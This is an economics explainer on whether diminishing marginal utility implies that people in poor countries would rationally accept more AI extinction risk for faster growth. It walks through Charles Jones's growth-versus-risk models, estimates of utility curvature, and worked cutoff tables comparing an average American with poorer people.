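# Diminishing marginal utility and the higher value of AI-driven growth in poor countries

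## The argument and the terms it uses

Diminishing marginal utility is the principle that each further dollar a person spends adds less to their wellbeing than the one before. Economists have long used it to think about taxes and insurance, and a few have recently applied it to artificial intelligence. AI might greatly speed up economic growth, but many AI researchers, including some at the leading companies, warn that it might also kill everyone. If extra consumption does more good for poor people than for rich people, the two groups may have reason to weigh that growth against that danger differently.

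### One gamble, two people

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) puts average consumption in the United States at around $40,000 a year, and American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. We can therefore compare an average American on $40,000 a year with someone on $800, or about $2.20 a day. The poorer person would be among the 811 million people who, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, were living on less than $3 a day in 2026.

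Suppose both people face the same gamble. Someone is about to switch on a very powerful AI that will either raise consumption growth everywhere from 2% a year to 10% or kill every human. After twenty years of 10% growth, the American would be spending about $269,000 a year, compared with $59,000 without the AI. The other person would be spending about $5,400, compared with $1,200. How large a chance of death should each of them accept?

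The two people have to share one decision, because there is only one AI and its risk falls on both of them whoever decides. If the American would accept a risk of at most 2% and the other person at most 20% (invented numbers), at least one of them will have to accept a choice they would not have made.

### Utility and its curve

Consumption means the goods and services a person uses in a year, measured in money. Utility is the wellbeing a person gets from consumption, and marginal utility is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of it.

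The claim that marginal utility diminishes goes back at least to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who made it in a Latin paper of 1738, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). A gain of a thousand ducats, Bernoulli wrote, "is more significant to a pauper than to a rich man". He allowed for exceptions, though he thought them very rare. For example, a rich prisoner who has two thousand ducats and needs two thousand more to buy his freedom may value the money more than a poorer man who is free would.

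On a graph of utility against consumption, the curve rises steeply at first, because the first few hundred dollars go on food and shelter. It then rises more and more slowly, though it never turns down. The slope at any point is the marginal utility there. The slope is steep for the person on $800 and gentle for the American, who is much further to the right.

Curvature, which economists write as γ (gamma), measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. With a curvature of 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. Bernoulli proposed this case, which economists call log utility. With a curvature of 2, each doubling cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter, and with a curvature of 3, to an eighth. Economists disagree about the right number, but even at 1, the next dollar does fifty times as much good for the person on $800 as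 for the American.

Curvature also determines whether utility has a ceiling. At a curvature of 1 or below, utility rises without limit, so enough money could in principle buy any amount of wellbeing. Above 1, utility approaches a level that no amount of consumption can exceed, and economists call it bounded. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary of Jones for non-economists, gives an example with a curvature of 2. Measured in years of today's American consumption, the average American's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth would raise that person's utility by only a sixth, so they might not risk much to get richer.

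### Putting life and money on one scale

To compare growth with a risk of death, economists need to know how much consumption people will give up to be safer. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. The agency stresses that the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Gilson (2026), in an article on Jones's later work, reports that at a VSL of $10 million, it is worth paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of one death.

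Jones converts the VSL into a value per year of life. If a 40-year-old has a VSL of $10 million and perhaps 40 years left, each year is worth about $250,000. That is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year, so Jones sets the value of a life-year at 6. Because this value is a multiple of the person's own consumption, it can differ between rich and poor people even when their desire to stay alive is equally strong.

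In this literature, extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. In one of his models, Jones treats it as a one-time risk taken when the AI goes into use. He also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. He grants that many people feel extinction is worse than that, and that their view would lead to more caution. He sets the utility of death at zero, so a life worth living must have a utility above zero. Anyone who applies the model to very poor people has to say how far above zero the utility of a life on $800 is.

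The planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone by adding up their expected wellbeing. It is a way to ask what the decision would be if everyone's interests counted. In reality, the people closest to the decision are those building the AI systems, and Jones has suggested that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

A growth-versus-risk model compares a world with the risky AI to a world with only baseline growth, which is the growth a country would have had anyway. The comparison gives the risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which using the AI still raises expected welfare.

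### What Jones wrote about rich and poor

Jones built his models around the average American and bases every cutoff in his tables on that person. He discusses the poor briefly, at the end of a section on how the value of life varies with consumption. He writes that people with low consumption, in the poorest countries and within the United States, "would be more willing to undertake gambles with their lives" to reach much higher living standards, because their marginal utility is high. People who are rich, or very averse to risk, "would be much less willing to take such gambles".

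Jones makes this remark in the paper without developing it. He does not calculate a cutoff for a poor country or ask what a planner should do when some of the people in the sum live on $40,000 and others on $800. He repeated the point for general readers in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). The article adds that big gains in living standards could make poorer nations more tolerant of AI's risks, and in it Jones cautions that none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

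The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar view through a different argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching AI that far exceeds human abilities would benefit people now alive. The main benefit he considers is a much longer life. He argues that people whose lives are going badly could rationally accept a higher risk of death for a chance at the abundance that might follow. Other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should therefore want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

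### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Extra consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich people.
2. So the extinction risk that people can reasonably tolerate for the sake of faster growth falls as their income rises.
3. A planner should add up everyone's wellbeing, wherever they live.
4. AI-driven growth will reach poor countries.
5. Poor countries cannot gain as much in some safer way.

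The argument is supposed to support two conclusions. The rich-country conclusion is that rich countries should accept less AI risk than poorer countries would. The planner conclusion is that a planner for the whole world should accept more AI risk than rich countries would accept for themselves. These are compatible, because an American official who considers only Americans' welfare has a reason to be careful but may have a reason to be less careful when considering everyone's.

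Premise 2 skips a step at the word "so". A dollar means more to poor people, but that alone doesn't show that they would tolerate more risk, because growth raises incomes by a percentage, not by the same amount for everyone. Jones's explanation in the SIEPR article, where an extra thousand dollars is "really valuable when you're poor", encourages readers to miss this. One year of 10% growth gives the American $4,000 and the other person $80. With a curvature of 1, the two gains do equal good, because the American gets fifty times the money and each dollar of it is worth a fiftieth as much.

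In that case the two differ only in what they stand to lose. Both are on the same utility curve, but the person on $800 is lower down it, so in the model that person loses less utility by dying than the American does. This is the less comfortable part of the argument. With a curvature above 1, the poorer person also gains more utility from the same percentage growth, so both effects make that person more willing to gamble. If the curve were nearly straight, the American's $4,000 would add far more utility than the other person's $80, and the American would be more willing to gamble. Jones shows that the value of a life-year, as a multiple of consumption, rises with consumption whenever curvature is 1 or more. Premise 2 rests on that result as well as on premise 1.

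The same utility curve can make a poor person more careful with money and readier to risk death for growth. Bernoulli gives an example of the caution with money. A very poor man comes by a lottery ticket that will pay either twenty thousand ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for nine thousand, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The sure nine thousand would carry the poor man up the steepest part of the curve, and the chance of eleven thousand more is not worth risking that. The AI gamble includes no such offer. The person on $800 a year stakes the rest of a life at or near that income, and nobody will pay them a large sure sum to give up the gamble.

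### What each conclusion needs

The rich-country conclusion depends only on premises 1 and 2. A government that cared only about people within its borders could accept it. The conclusion would hold even if AI raised no incomes in poor countries, because it concerns how much rich people stand to gain and lose.

The planner conclusion needs all five premises. Without premise 3, the gains of the person on $800 would not be counted. Under premise 3, everyone counts equally, so the poor get no extra weight. Bostrom distinguishes two reasons to give a hundred-dollar bill to a poor person rather than a rich one. The first is that the poor person may benefit more from it. The second is that the poor person is worse off overall, and so might have a stronger claim to the money even if the rich person would benefit just as much. Philosophers call the second view prioritarianism. The planner relies only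 on the first reason, and someone who also accepts the second would give the gains of poor countries still more weight.

Premise 4 can reverse the planner conclusion. Extinction would reach poor and rich countries at the same time, but growth might reach poor countries late or hardly at all. If it never came, the person on $800 would bear the full risk without any benefit, and a planner who counted that person should accept less risk than rich countries would. Bostrom does not consider which countries would gain. Forecasts of how far AI's benefits will spread vary widely. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that developing countries could make a century's progress in a decade, provided governments close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving modeled the effects of transformative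 AI, meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work, and of the adoption lag, the number of years by which poor countries trail rich ones in using it productively. In the central scenario, the lag leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook because the gamble, as first described, offers the two people only the risky AI or 2% growth. Real governments have other options. A poor country might get some of the same growth from cheaper electricity, from AI systems too weak to threaten anyone, or from the same powerful AI a few years later, once researchers had made it safer. The more of the gain the country could get in these ways, the less the risky AI would add, and the less extinction risk a planner could justify on that country's behalf.

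## How much more extra consumption is worth to poor people

Few economists doubt that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. They disagree about how much more, and the argument about AI depends on the answer.

### The formula

Most work on this question assumes that curvature is the same at every level of consumption. Let c be a person's consumption as a fraction of the US average, and γ the curvature. Utility is then

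u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ)

or simply log c when γ is 1. Marginal utility is

u′(c) = c^(−γ)

The average American has a c of 1, so their marginal utility is 1 whatever the curvature γ. Someone living on $800 a year has a c of 1/50, so an extra dollar is worth 50^γ times as much to them as to the American. For someone living on $8,000 a year, a fifth of the American's consumption, it is worth 5^γ times as much.

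Adding any constant to the first formula leaves the second unchanged, so it doesn't affect the value of an extra dollar. The constant matters when death is a possible outcome, because it determines how much better than death a life at a given income is.

### Dollars and percentages

Growth raises consumption by a percentage, so the argument depends on the value of an extra 1%. For a person with consumption c, an extra 1% is worth c/100 times c^(−γ), or c^(1−γ)/100. The table shows the value of each gain to a poorer person as a multiple of its value to the average American.

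| Curvature (γ) | Extra $1, person on $8,000 | Extra $1, person on $800 | Extra 1%, person on $8,000 | Extra 1%, person on $800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 7.5 | 133 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 354 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 2,500 | 5 | 50 |

The extra dollar is worth more to the poorer person in every row, but the extra 1% of consumption is worth more to them only in the rows where curvature is above 1.

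The ratios for an extra 1% also hold for very large gains. If growth multiplies a person's consumption by k, their utility rises by

c^(1−γ) × (k^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ)

and only the first factor depends on how rich the person was to begin with. So if both people get twenty years of 10% growth instead of 2%, the gain does fifty times as much good for the person on $800 at a curvature of 2, and exactly as much good for both of them at a curvature of 1.

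Most discussions of diminishing marginal utility concern policies that move dollars around. For example, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that US agencies are biased against people on low incomes when they add up a policy's costs and benefits in unweighted dollars. An extra dollar is the right unit for judging such policies. It would also be the right unit for AI if governments taxed AI companies and sent everyone in the world an equal cheque, but not if AI makes every economy grow faster by the same percentage.

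### Estimates from life ratings

The most direct way to estimate curvature is to ask people how happy they are and compare their answers with their incomes. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell did this in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2007), using about 212,000 answers from six large surveys that covered over 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They included only people aged 30 to 55, whose income in any one year is a fair guide to their usual income, and adjusted for sex, age, education, marriage and work. They then tried curvatures from 0 to 3 to find which made the formula best fit the answers.

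The best fit in each survey was between 1.19 and 1.34. For all six combined, it was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.37. At 1.26, an extra 1% is worth 2.8 times as much to the person on $800 as to the American, with a range of 1.9 to 4.3 times across the confidence interval.

A scale that stops at 10 could distort these numbers. Someone who already answers 9 has little room to report feeling better, so marginal utility might seem to fall faster than it does. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this in a German survey that questioned the same people every year. Near the top of the scale, answers differed less from what people's circumstances predicted, as one would expect if each step there represented a larger difference in feeling. Correcting for this lowered the combined estimate only slightly, to 1.24.

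It is harder to know whether the result applies between countries. A Dane and a Pole who feel equally happy may not choose the same number, so Layard and colleagues gave each country its own baseline. That was sensible, but it means they in effect compared people only with others in the same country, and not people like the American with people like the person on $800. They also say that their evidence cannot explain the Easterlin paradox, the finding that reported happiness has changed little over time even as incomes have grown. If people enjoy a higher income partly because it puts them ahead of their neighbours, growth that raises everyone's income will do less good than a comparison between neighbours suggests.

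Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo (2014), in *Risk Aversion at the Country Level*, included many more poor countries. In the 2006 Gallup World Poll, people placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible), and the paper fitted the same kind of curve to the answers of 40,655 people in 75 countries. Despite its title, it did not study how people choose between risks. The average curvature was 0.98, with 1.00 across the 52 developing countries and 0.92 across the 23 developed ones.

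Each country's estimate is rough because it is based on only about 540 people, so the averages are more reliable than any single country's number. The individual estimates range from 0 to 3. The researchers could not rule out a curvature of 1 in 42 of the developing countries, but also could not rule out 0 in 18 of them, or 2 in 16.

The small difference between 0.98 and 1.26 matters here, because at 0.98 an extra 1% is worth slightly less to the person on $800 than to the American, and at 1.26 it is worth more. Layard and colleagues have the more precise estimate, but five of their six surveys cover only Europe or the United States. The sixth, the World Values Survey, covers 50 countries around the world and gave 1.25, which is some reason to think the higher figure isn't peculiar to rich countries. The textbook *Wellbeing* uses the log curve and connects it with the Weber–Fechner effect,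 a general pattern in perception where the felt size of a change in light or sound depends on the percentage change. Taken together, the life ratings suggest a curvature between 1 and 1.3, which would make an extra 1% worth between one and about three times as much to the person on $800 as to the American.

### Estimates from taxes, saving and insurance

Other researchers infer curvature from what people and governments do. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) brings together the British evidence for the UK Treasury, which needs an estimate of curvature to compare costs and benefits at different dates. If people will be richer in thirty years, an extra pound will do less for them than it does for people today.

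One method estimates curvature from income tax rates, assuming the government sets them so that everyone loses the same amount of utility by paying tax. With log utility, which has a curvature of 1, that would mean a flat tax, because losing 20% of their income would hurt everyone equally. If the rich pay a higher share, the implied curvature is above 1. For example, if someone pays 20% of their income in tax overall and 30% on the last pound they earn, the implied curvature is log 0.7 ÷ log 0.8, or about 1.6. Groom and Maddison got 1.5 from recent British tax rates.

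Groom and Maddison also looked at saving. A person with a sharply curved utility function dislikes uneven spending, so they put off little of it even when interest rates are high. British data on spending and interest rates gave an estimate of about 1.6, and data on how much insurance people buy gave 2.19. Pooling these figures with a British estimate from life ratings gave 1.53. The average across 158 American and British studies, most of them about spending over time, is similar at 1.61, though its confidence interval runs from 1.18 to 2.05.

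At an elasticity of 1.53, an extra 1% of consumption is worth eight times as much to the person on $800 as to the American. That would support the argument about AI much more than the life ratings do, but the evidence is less direct, because tax rates also depend on lobbying, the need to keep people working and what voters think is fair. Demand for insurance also depends on how well people understand the contracts.

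Freeman and Groom note that estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility based on how much aid donor countries give can be below 1. Taken literally, this would make the same percentage growth worth more to rich people than to poor people. But a government that cared little about foreigners would give little aid even if marginal utility fell quickly, so these low estimates may have more to do with whose wellbeing donors count than with how fast marginal utility falls.

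### Experts and governments

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 experts on how governments should weigh the future (*Discounting Disentangled*, 2018). The mean answer for curvature was 1.35, but the median and the most common answer were both 1, so a minority with high numbers must have pulled the mean up. Most of the experts did not follow the simple formula that contains curvature when they recommended a discount rate, the rate at which a government marks down future benefits, so some may have had little reason to think hard about the number. In a later survey of philosophers, which Freeman and Groom cite, the median was 1.25.

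In June 2026, Freeman and Groom also recommended 1.25, and put the plausible range for the UK at 1 to 1.5. They call their figure a "deliberate social calibration", meaning that they chose it after looking at all the evidence rather than taking it from a single method. They note that the British government was then using 1 to compare consumption at different dates and 1.3 to compare consumption between different people. WDEZ later reported that the Treasury would cut its discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, the rate the review had proposed. Since the discount rate also depends on expected growth and risk, the cut does not by itself show that the Treasury accepts 1.25.

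In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget adopted a curvature of 1.4 in Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on judging regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office withdrew that version in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 version, which does not specify a curvature.

### One number, three jobs

These methods all produce a value for γ, but they do not all measure the same thing. In the standard model, a single curve determines how much people dislike risk, how much a planner dislikes inequality between people, and how much people or governments dislike uneven consumption over time.

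The amounts $20,000 and $60,000 could be the two possible results of a coin toss, the consumption of two people in the same year, or one person's consumption in two different years. If we ignore any preference for having things sooner, the model averages the two utilities in each case, so it must treat all three cases alike. With log utility, consumption of $34,600 for certain, for each person, or in each year would be just as good, and with a curvature of 2, $30,000 would be enough.

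People may not be so consistent. Someone might pay a lot to avoid the coin toss because they find uncertainty unbearable, but not mind lean years followed by good ones. Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo point out that economists have models with separate numbers for risk and time. Freeman and Groom recommend using one value for comparisons between dates and between people, but they describe this as a convention that keeps the guidance simple and don't claim that the two are equal.

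Estimates from risky choices vary the most. Layard and colleagues cite a study of game shows in which contestants hardly minded risk, and a study of insurance purchases that implied a curvature of more than 10. The standard model needs a curvature of about 30 to explain why shares have paid so much more than safe bonds. Curvatures this high can't describe how much good money does for different people, because even at 10, an extra dollar would be worth about a hundred thousand trillion times as much to the person on $800 as to the American.

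Estimates from tax rates may partly reflect voters' belief that it is fair for the rich to pay more, regardless of how much wellbeing each person gets from a pound. If so, the estimated curvature is too high for a planner who gives the worse-off no extra weight.

Freeman and Groom suggest a way to check whether a curvature value is reasonable for comparing people. Suppose a planner can take money from a richer person and give it to a poorer one, but some of it is lost on the way. If the richer person consumes twice as much, the transfer still does good as long as less than 50% is lost at a curvature of 1, less than 58% at 1.25 and less than 75% at 2. For the American and the person on $800, the limits are 98%, 99.2% and 99.96%. At a curvature of 2, the planner would be willing to take almost $25 from the American to give the other person one cent. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason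 to doubt that 2 is the right number for comparing people, even if it describes how people behave when they buy insurance.

The argument about AI involves more than one of the three jobs. To decide whether to accept the gamble, the person on $800 has to judge how much better their own life would be at $5,400 a year than at $1,200, and evidence about risk and time is relevant to that judgment. A planner who adds this person's gain to the American's is comparing two people, and the life ratings are closer to the evidence needed for that comparison.

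### Comparing wellbeing between people

All the figures for a planner assume that one person's wellbeing can be compared with another's. Hammitt (2026) writes that there is no objective way to do this. Each method of estimating how marginal utility depends on income requires strong assumptions, which its users do not always recognize, and Hammitt concludes that the choice of weights must be a matter of judgment. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* criticizes the 2023 US weights partly for assuming that everyone has the same utility function.

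*The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell 2006), an earlier draft of their paper, answers this sort of worry more fully than the later version. It argues that if everyone used the happiness scale in their own way, the answers would show little pattern. But survey after survey finds similar effects of income, employment and marriage. People's ratings of their own happiness also match the ratings that friends and even strangers give them, and correlate with activity in the parts of the brain that register good and bad feelings. This is decent evidence that people mean roughly the same thing by a step up the scale, though, as Layard and colleagues admit, it is weaker evidence that they all start from the same place on it.

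An official who refuses to compare what a dollar is worth to different people still makes that comparison when they add up costs and benefits in plain dollars and treat the total as a measure of wellbeing. This method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which is much less believable than assuming it is worth more to poor people.

The objection doesn't affect the conclusion about rich countries. If all of someone's utilities were ten times larger, their possible gain and loss from the gamble would grow by the same factor, so the tolerable risk would stay the same. Someone who thinks wellbeing can never be compared across people could still say Americans should accept less risk than people in poor countries, provided each person's utility curve has roughly the shape economists assume.

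The planner conclusion does need the comparison, and the objection weakens it more for percentage gains than for dollar gains. With log utility, Americans would have to feel everything fifty times as intensely as people in poor countries before an extra dollar was worth as much to the average American as to the person on $800, which is hard to take seriously. For an extra 1%, 2.7 times would be enough at the curvature of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend.

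## How economic models turn income into a tolerable extinction risk

Jones wrote two small models to weigh what people would gain from AI-driven growth against what they would lose by dying. In the first, the AI adds some danger for every year it runs, and people decide when to switch it off. In the second, all the danger comes when people switch the AI on, and they decide whether to do so.

Jones's formulas apply to any level of consumption, so we can compare the average American with someone living on $8,000 a year, a fifth as much.

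### One more year of AI

In the first model, each year of AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. If consumption starts at c₀, then after T years it is

c = c₀ × e^(gT)

and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all T years of growth and risk happen at once. Either everyone dies, or everyone lives on at the new level of consumption for good. Nothing except the AI makes the economy grow.

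Suppose people have run the AI for a while and are wondering about another year. With probability δ they will lose the utility of every future year, so the expected loss is δ × u(c) for each of those years. If they survive, they will consume g × c more in each future year, and each extra unit is worth u′(c). The number of people and the rate at which they discount the future multiply both sides equally, so they cancel. Another year is worth it as long as

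δ × u(c) ≤ g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) ≤ g ÷ δ

The left side is v(c), the value of a life-year. Dividing utility by u′(c) turns it into money, and dividing again by c turns the money into years of consumption. The right side, g/δ, is the percentage growth that the AI delivers for each percentage point of risk. When curvature is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer, so they should run the AI until v(c) reaches g/δ, or not at all if v(c) is already above it.

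### Where the 6 comes in

With the utility of death set at zero, the utility formula needs a constant that makes life better than death, and the American value of a life-year supplies it. At a consumption of 1, marginal utility is also 1, so v(1) is simply u(1), and it has to equal 6. The full formula is therefore

u(c) = 6 + (c^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ)

or 6 + log c when γ is 1, where log means the natural logarithm. The value of a life-year then works out as follows:

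- γ = 1: v(c) = 6 + log c
- γ = 1.25: v(c) = 10c^0.25 − 4
- γ = 2: v(c) = 7c − 1
- γ = 3: v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5

Under all four utility functions, a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American. The functions differ in how quickly this value changes for richer or poorer people. With log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold from the American average before a life-year is worth 10 years of consumption, but with a curvature of 2, it has to rise only 57%.

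### What the average American would accept

Jones assumes that the AI delivers growth of 10% a year, five times the US average over the past 150 years. He chose this high rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He tries values of 1% and 2% for δ, which he calls "completely made up".

A value of 6 means that a 1% chance of death is as bad for the American as losing 6% of their consumption. A 10% gain in consumption more than makes up for that, so they would switch the AI on. A 2% chance of death is as bad as losing 12%, which the same gain doesn't cover, so at δ = 2% the American should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of their utility function.

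At δ = 1%, the American runs the AI until v(c) reaches 10. With log utility, the condition is 6 + log c = 10, so consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so the American accepts a 33% risk that everyone dies. With a curvature of 2, the condition becomes 7c − 1 = 10, so consumption grows by a factor of 1.57, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. With a curvature of 3, it takes 2.4 years and the risk is 2%.

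### The same decision on $8,000 a year

For the person on $8,000, the only difference is that starting consumption is 0.2 instead of 1. With log utility, their value of a life-year is 6 + log 0.2, or 4.39. A 2% chance of death is as bad for them as losing 8.8% of consumption, so they would switch on an AI that the American would refuse.

Their stopping point is the same as the American's, because v(c) depends on what a person consumes now and not on where they started. At δ = 1% and log utility, they too run the AI until consumption reaches 54.6. The number of years is

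T = log(54.6 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.1 = 56

and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.56), or 43%. At a curvature of 2, the stopping point is 1.57, so T is log(1.57 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.1, or 20.6 years, and the total risk is 19%.

At δ = 2%, both stop when v(c) is 5. With log utility, this means log c is −1, so consumption is 0.37, or $14,700 a year. Reaching that level from $8,000 takes 6.1 years and carries an extinction risk of 11.5%. With a curvature of 2, 7c − 1 = 5, so consumption is 0.857, or $34,300 a year. Reaching that level takes 14.6 years and carries a risk of 25%.

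The table adds a curvature of 1.25, which Freeman and Groom recommend. The American's figures for curvatures of 1 and 2 come from Jones, and the others follow from his formulas.

| Curvature (γ) | Yearly risk (δ) | Years of AI, American | Total risk, American | Years of AI, person on $8,000 | Total risk, person on $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 33% | 56 | 43% |
| 1.25 | 1% | 13.5 | 13% | 29.6 | 26% |
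| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 4% | 20.6 | 19% |
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0% | 6.1 | 11.5% |
| 1.25 | 2% | 0 | 0% | 11.9 | 21% |
| 2 | 2% | 0 | 0% | 14.6 | 25% |

At δ = 1%, the poorer person wants to run the AI for 16 years longer than the American at every curvature, which is how long consumption takes to grow fivefold at 10% a year. In this model, both want to stop the AI at the same level of consumption, but the poorer person reaches it later.

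At a curvature of 2, the person on $8,000 accepts more total risk from the more dangerous AI, 25% instead of 19%. Doubling the yearly danger shortens the run by less than half, from 20.6 years to 14.6, so the total risk rises. The run stays long because extra income matters so much to someone on $8,000 that even a very dangerous AI is worth running for a decade.

### How far to trust the comparison

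With a curvature of 2, v(c) at $8,000 is implausibly low. It is 7 × 0.2 − 1, or 0.4, which would mean that a person values a whole year of life at less than five months of their own consumption. Jones passes on the economist Sherwin Rosen's objection that the value shouldn't be below 1, because people would surely give up their consumption in order to have their consumption. With a curvature of 1.25 the value is 2.7, and with a curvature of 1 it is 4.4, neither of which is absurd. The comparison is therefore more believable in the rows where rich and poor are closer together.

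Lower incomes make the problem worse. With a curvature of 2, life on less than about $5,700 a year has a lower value in the formula than death, so the formula can't sensibly be applied to the person on $800. It still works for that person with log utility, and implies that they would accept a total risk of 55% at δ = 1% and 44% at δ = 2%.

There is also some evidence against the shape of the curve. In these models, when consumption rises by 1%, the VSL rises by γ + 1/v percent, which is about 1.17% for the average American with log utility. In slides discussing Jones's later work, Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed lists studies that estimate this increase at roughly 0.5% to 1%. That would imply a curvature of only 0.3 to 0.8, well below what the life ratings suggest. If the VSL rises no faster than consumption, v(c) does not rise with income, and the person on $8,000 has no more reason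 than the American to switch the AI on. So both the direction and the size of the result depend on how much people at different incomes will give up for safety.

Total risk in this model depends only on g/δ, the ratio of growth to yearly risk, so an AI with 5% growth and a 1% yearly risk gives the same totals as one with 10% growth and a 2% risk. The American will start the AI only if the ratio is above 6. The person on $8,000 needs a ratio above 4.4 with log utility, or above 2.7 with a curvature of 1.25. If growth is 10%, the two disagree about starting when the yearly risk is between 1.7% and 2.3% with log utility, or between 1.7% and 3.7% with a curvature of 1.25. Outside these ranges they agree about whether to start, though not always about when to stop.

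Jones's more recent work gives reasons to expect a lower ratio. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth depends on "weak links", the tasks not yet automated that hold up everything else. These delay the large gains from AI but may also bring the dangers forward, because an AI that is superhuman at one thing, such as writing software, could help someone attack a bank or a virology lab long before it can run an economy. In slides on the same work (February 2026), Jones reports simulations in which growth eventually takes off, "but slowly".

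The first model also leaves out the growth that would happen anyway. Houlden added 2% baseline growth and let the risk arrive over time. With nearly log utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, these changes cut the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. With the two higher curvatures, a planner would no longer switch it on at average American consumption. But at a curvature of 2, the person on $8,000 would still switch it on, because the first year of AI would be worth several times their expected loss from the risk.

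### A risk taken once

Jones's second model includes baseline consumption growth of 2% a year. Switching on the AI kills everyone immediately with some probability, and otherwise raises growth to 10% a year forever. The planner adds up the utility of every future year, counting each one 2% less than the year before. Half of that discount comes from ordinary mortality of 1% a year, and the other half from putting less weight on the future, after allowing for births.

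The risk cutoff is the probability at which the two options are equally good:

cutoff = 1 − (total utility without AI ÷ total utility with AI)

Put another way, it is the gain from the AI divided by everything people would have if the AI went well.

At a curvature of 2 the sums are short. A person's utility in any year is 7 − 1/c. Adding up the 7 over all future years at a 2% discount rate gives 7 ÷ 0.02, or 350. Adding up the 1/c gives (1 ÷ c₀) ÷ (0.02 + g), because growth shrinks this part every year. For the average American, total utility is therefore

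- without AI: 350 − 1 ÷ 0.04 = 325
- with AI: 350 − 1 ÷ 0.12 = 341.7

and the cutoff is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. For the person on $8,000, 1 ÷ c₀ is 5, so the totals are

- without AI: 350 − 5 ÷ 0.04 = 225
- with AI: 350 − 5 ÷ 0.12 = 308.3

and the cutoff is 27%.

The highest extinction risk the American would accept in Jones's model falls from 35% at a curvature of 1.01, which is almost log utility, to 4.9% at 2 and 1.9% at 3. The next table compares the American with the poorer person and gives utility in years of today's average American consumption.

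| Curvature (γ) | Gain from AI, American | Total with AI, American | Cutoff, American | Gain from AI, person on $8,000 | Total with AI, person on $8,000 | Cutoff, person on $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 189 | 538 | 35% | 192 | 461 | 42% |
| 1.25 | 71 | 411 | 17% | 106 | 367 | 29% |
| 2 | 16.7 | 342 | 4.9% | 83.3 | 308 | 27% |

The two people gain almost the same amount when utility is close to logarithmic. At a curvature of 2, the poorer person gains five times as much, and the difference in what they stand to lose hardly matters. Raising curvature from 1.01 to 2 also lowers the American's cutoff much more. It falls to a seventh of its value, because the American is already near the ceiling on utility, while the poorer person's cutoff falls only from 42% to 27%.

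This model gives both people the same 2% baseline. Jones's formulas imply that a country already growing fast would accept less risk, since it would become rich without the AI.

### If consumption became unlimited

Some people expect AI to bring a singularity, which Jones represents as infinite consumption from the first day. With a curvature of 1 or less, infinite consumption means infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that economists usually work with curvatures above 1.

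Above 1, the ceiling on utility keeps the answer finite. If g₀ is baseline growth and r is the discount rate, the cutoff for unlimited consumption is

1 ÷ (1 + (γ − 1) × v(c₀)) × 1 ÷ (1 + (γ − 1) × g₀ ÷ r)

The first fraction is the share of the maximum possible utility that a person does not yet have. At a curvature of 2, the average American has 6 out of 7, so the fraction is 1/7. The person on $8,000 has 2 out of 7, so the fraction is 5/7. The second fraction accounts for baseline growth, which would close part of the gap anyway. With g₀ and r both at 2%, it is 1/2 for both people.

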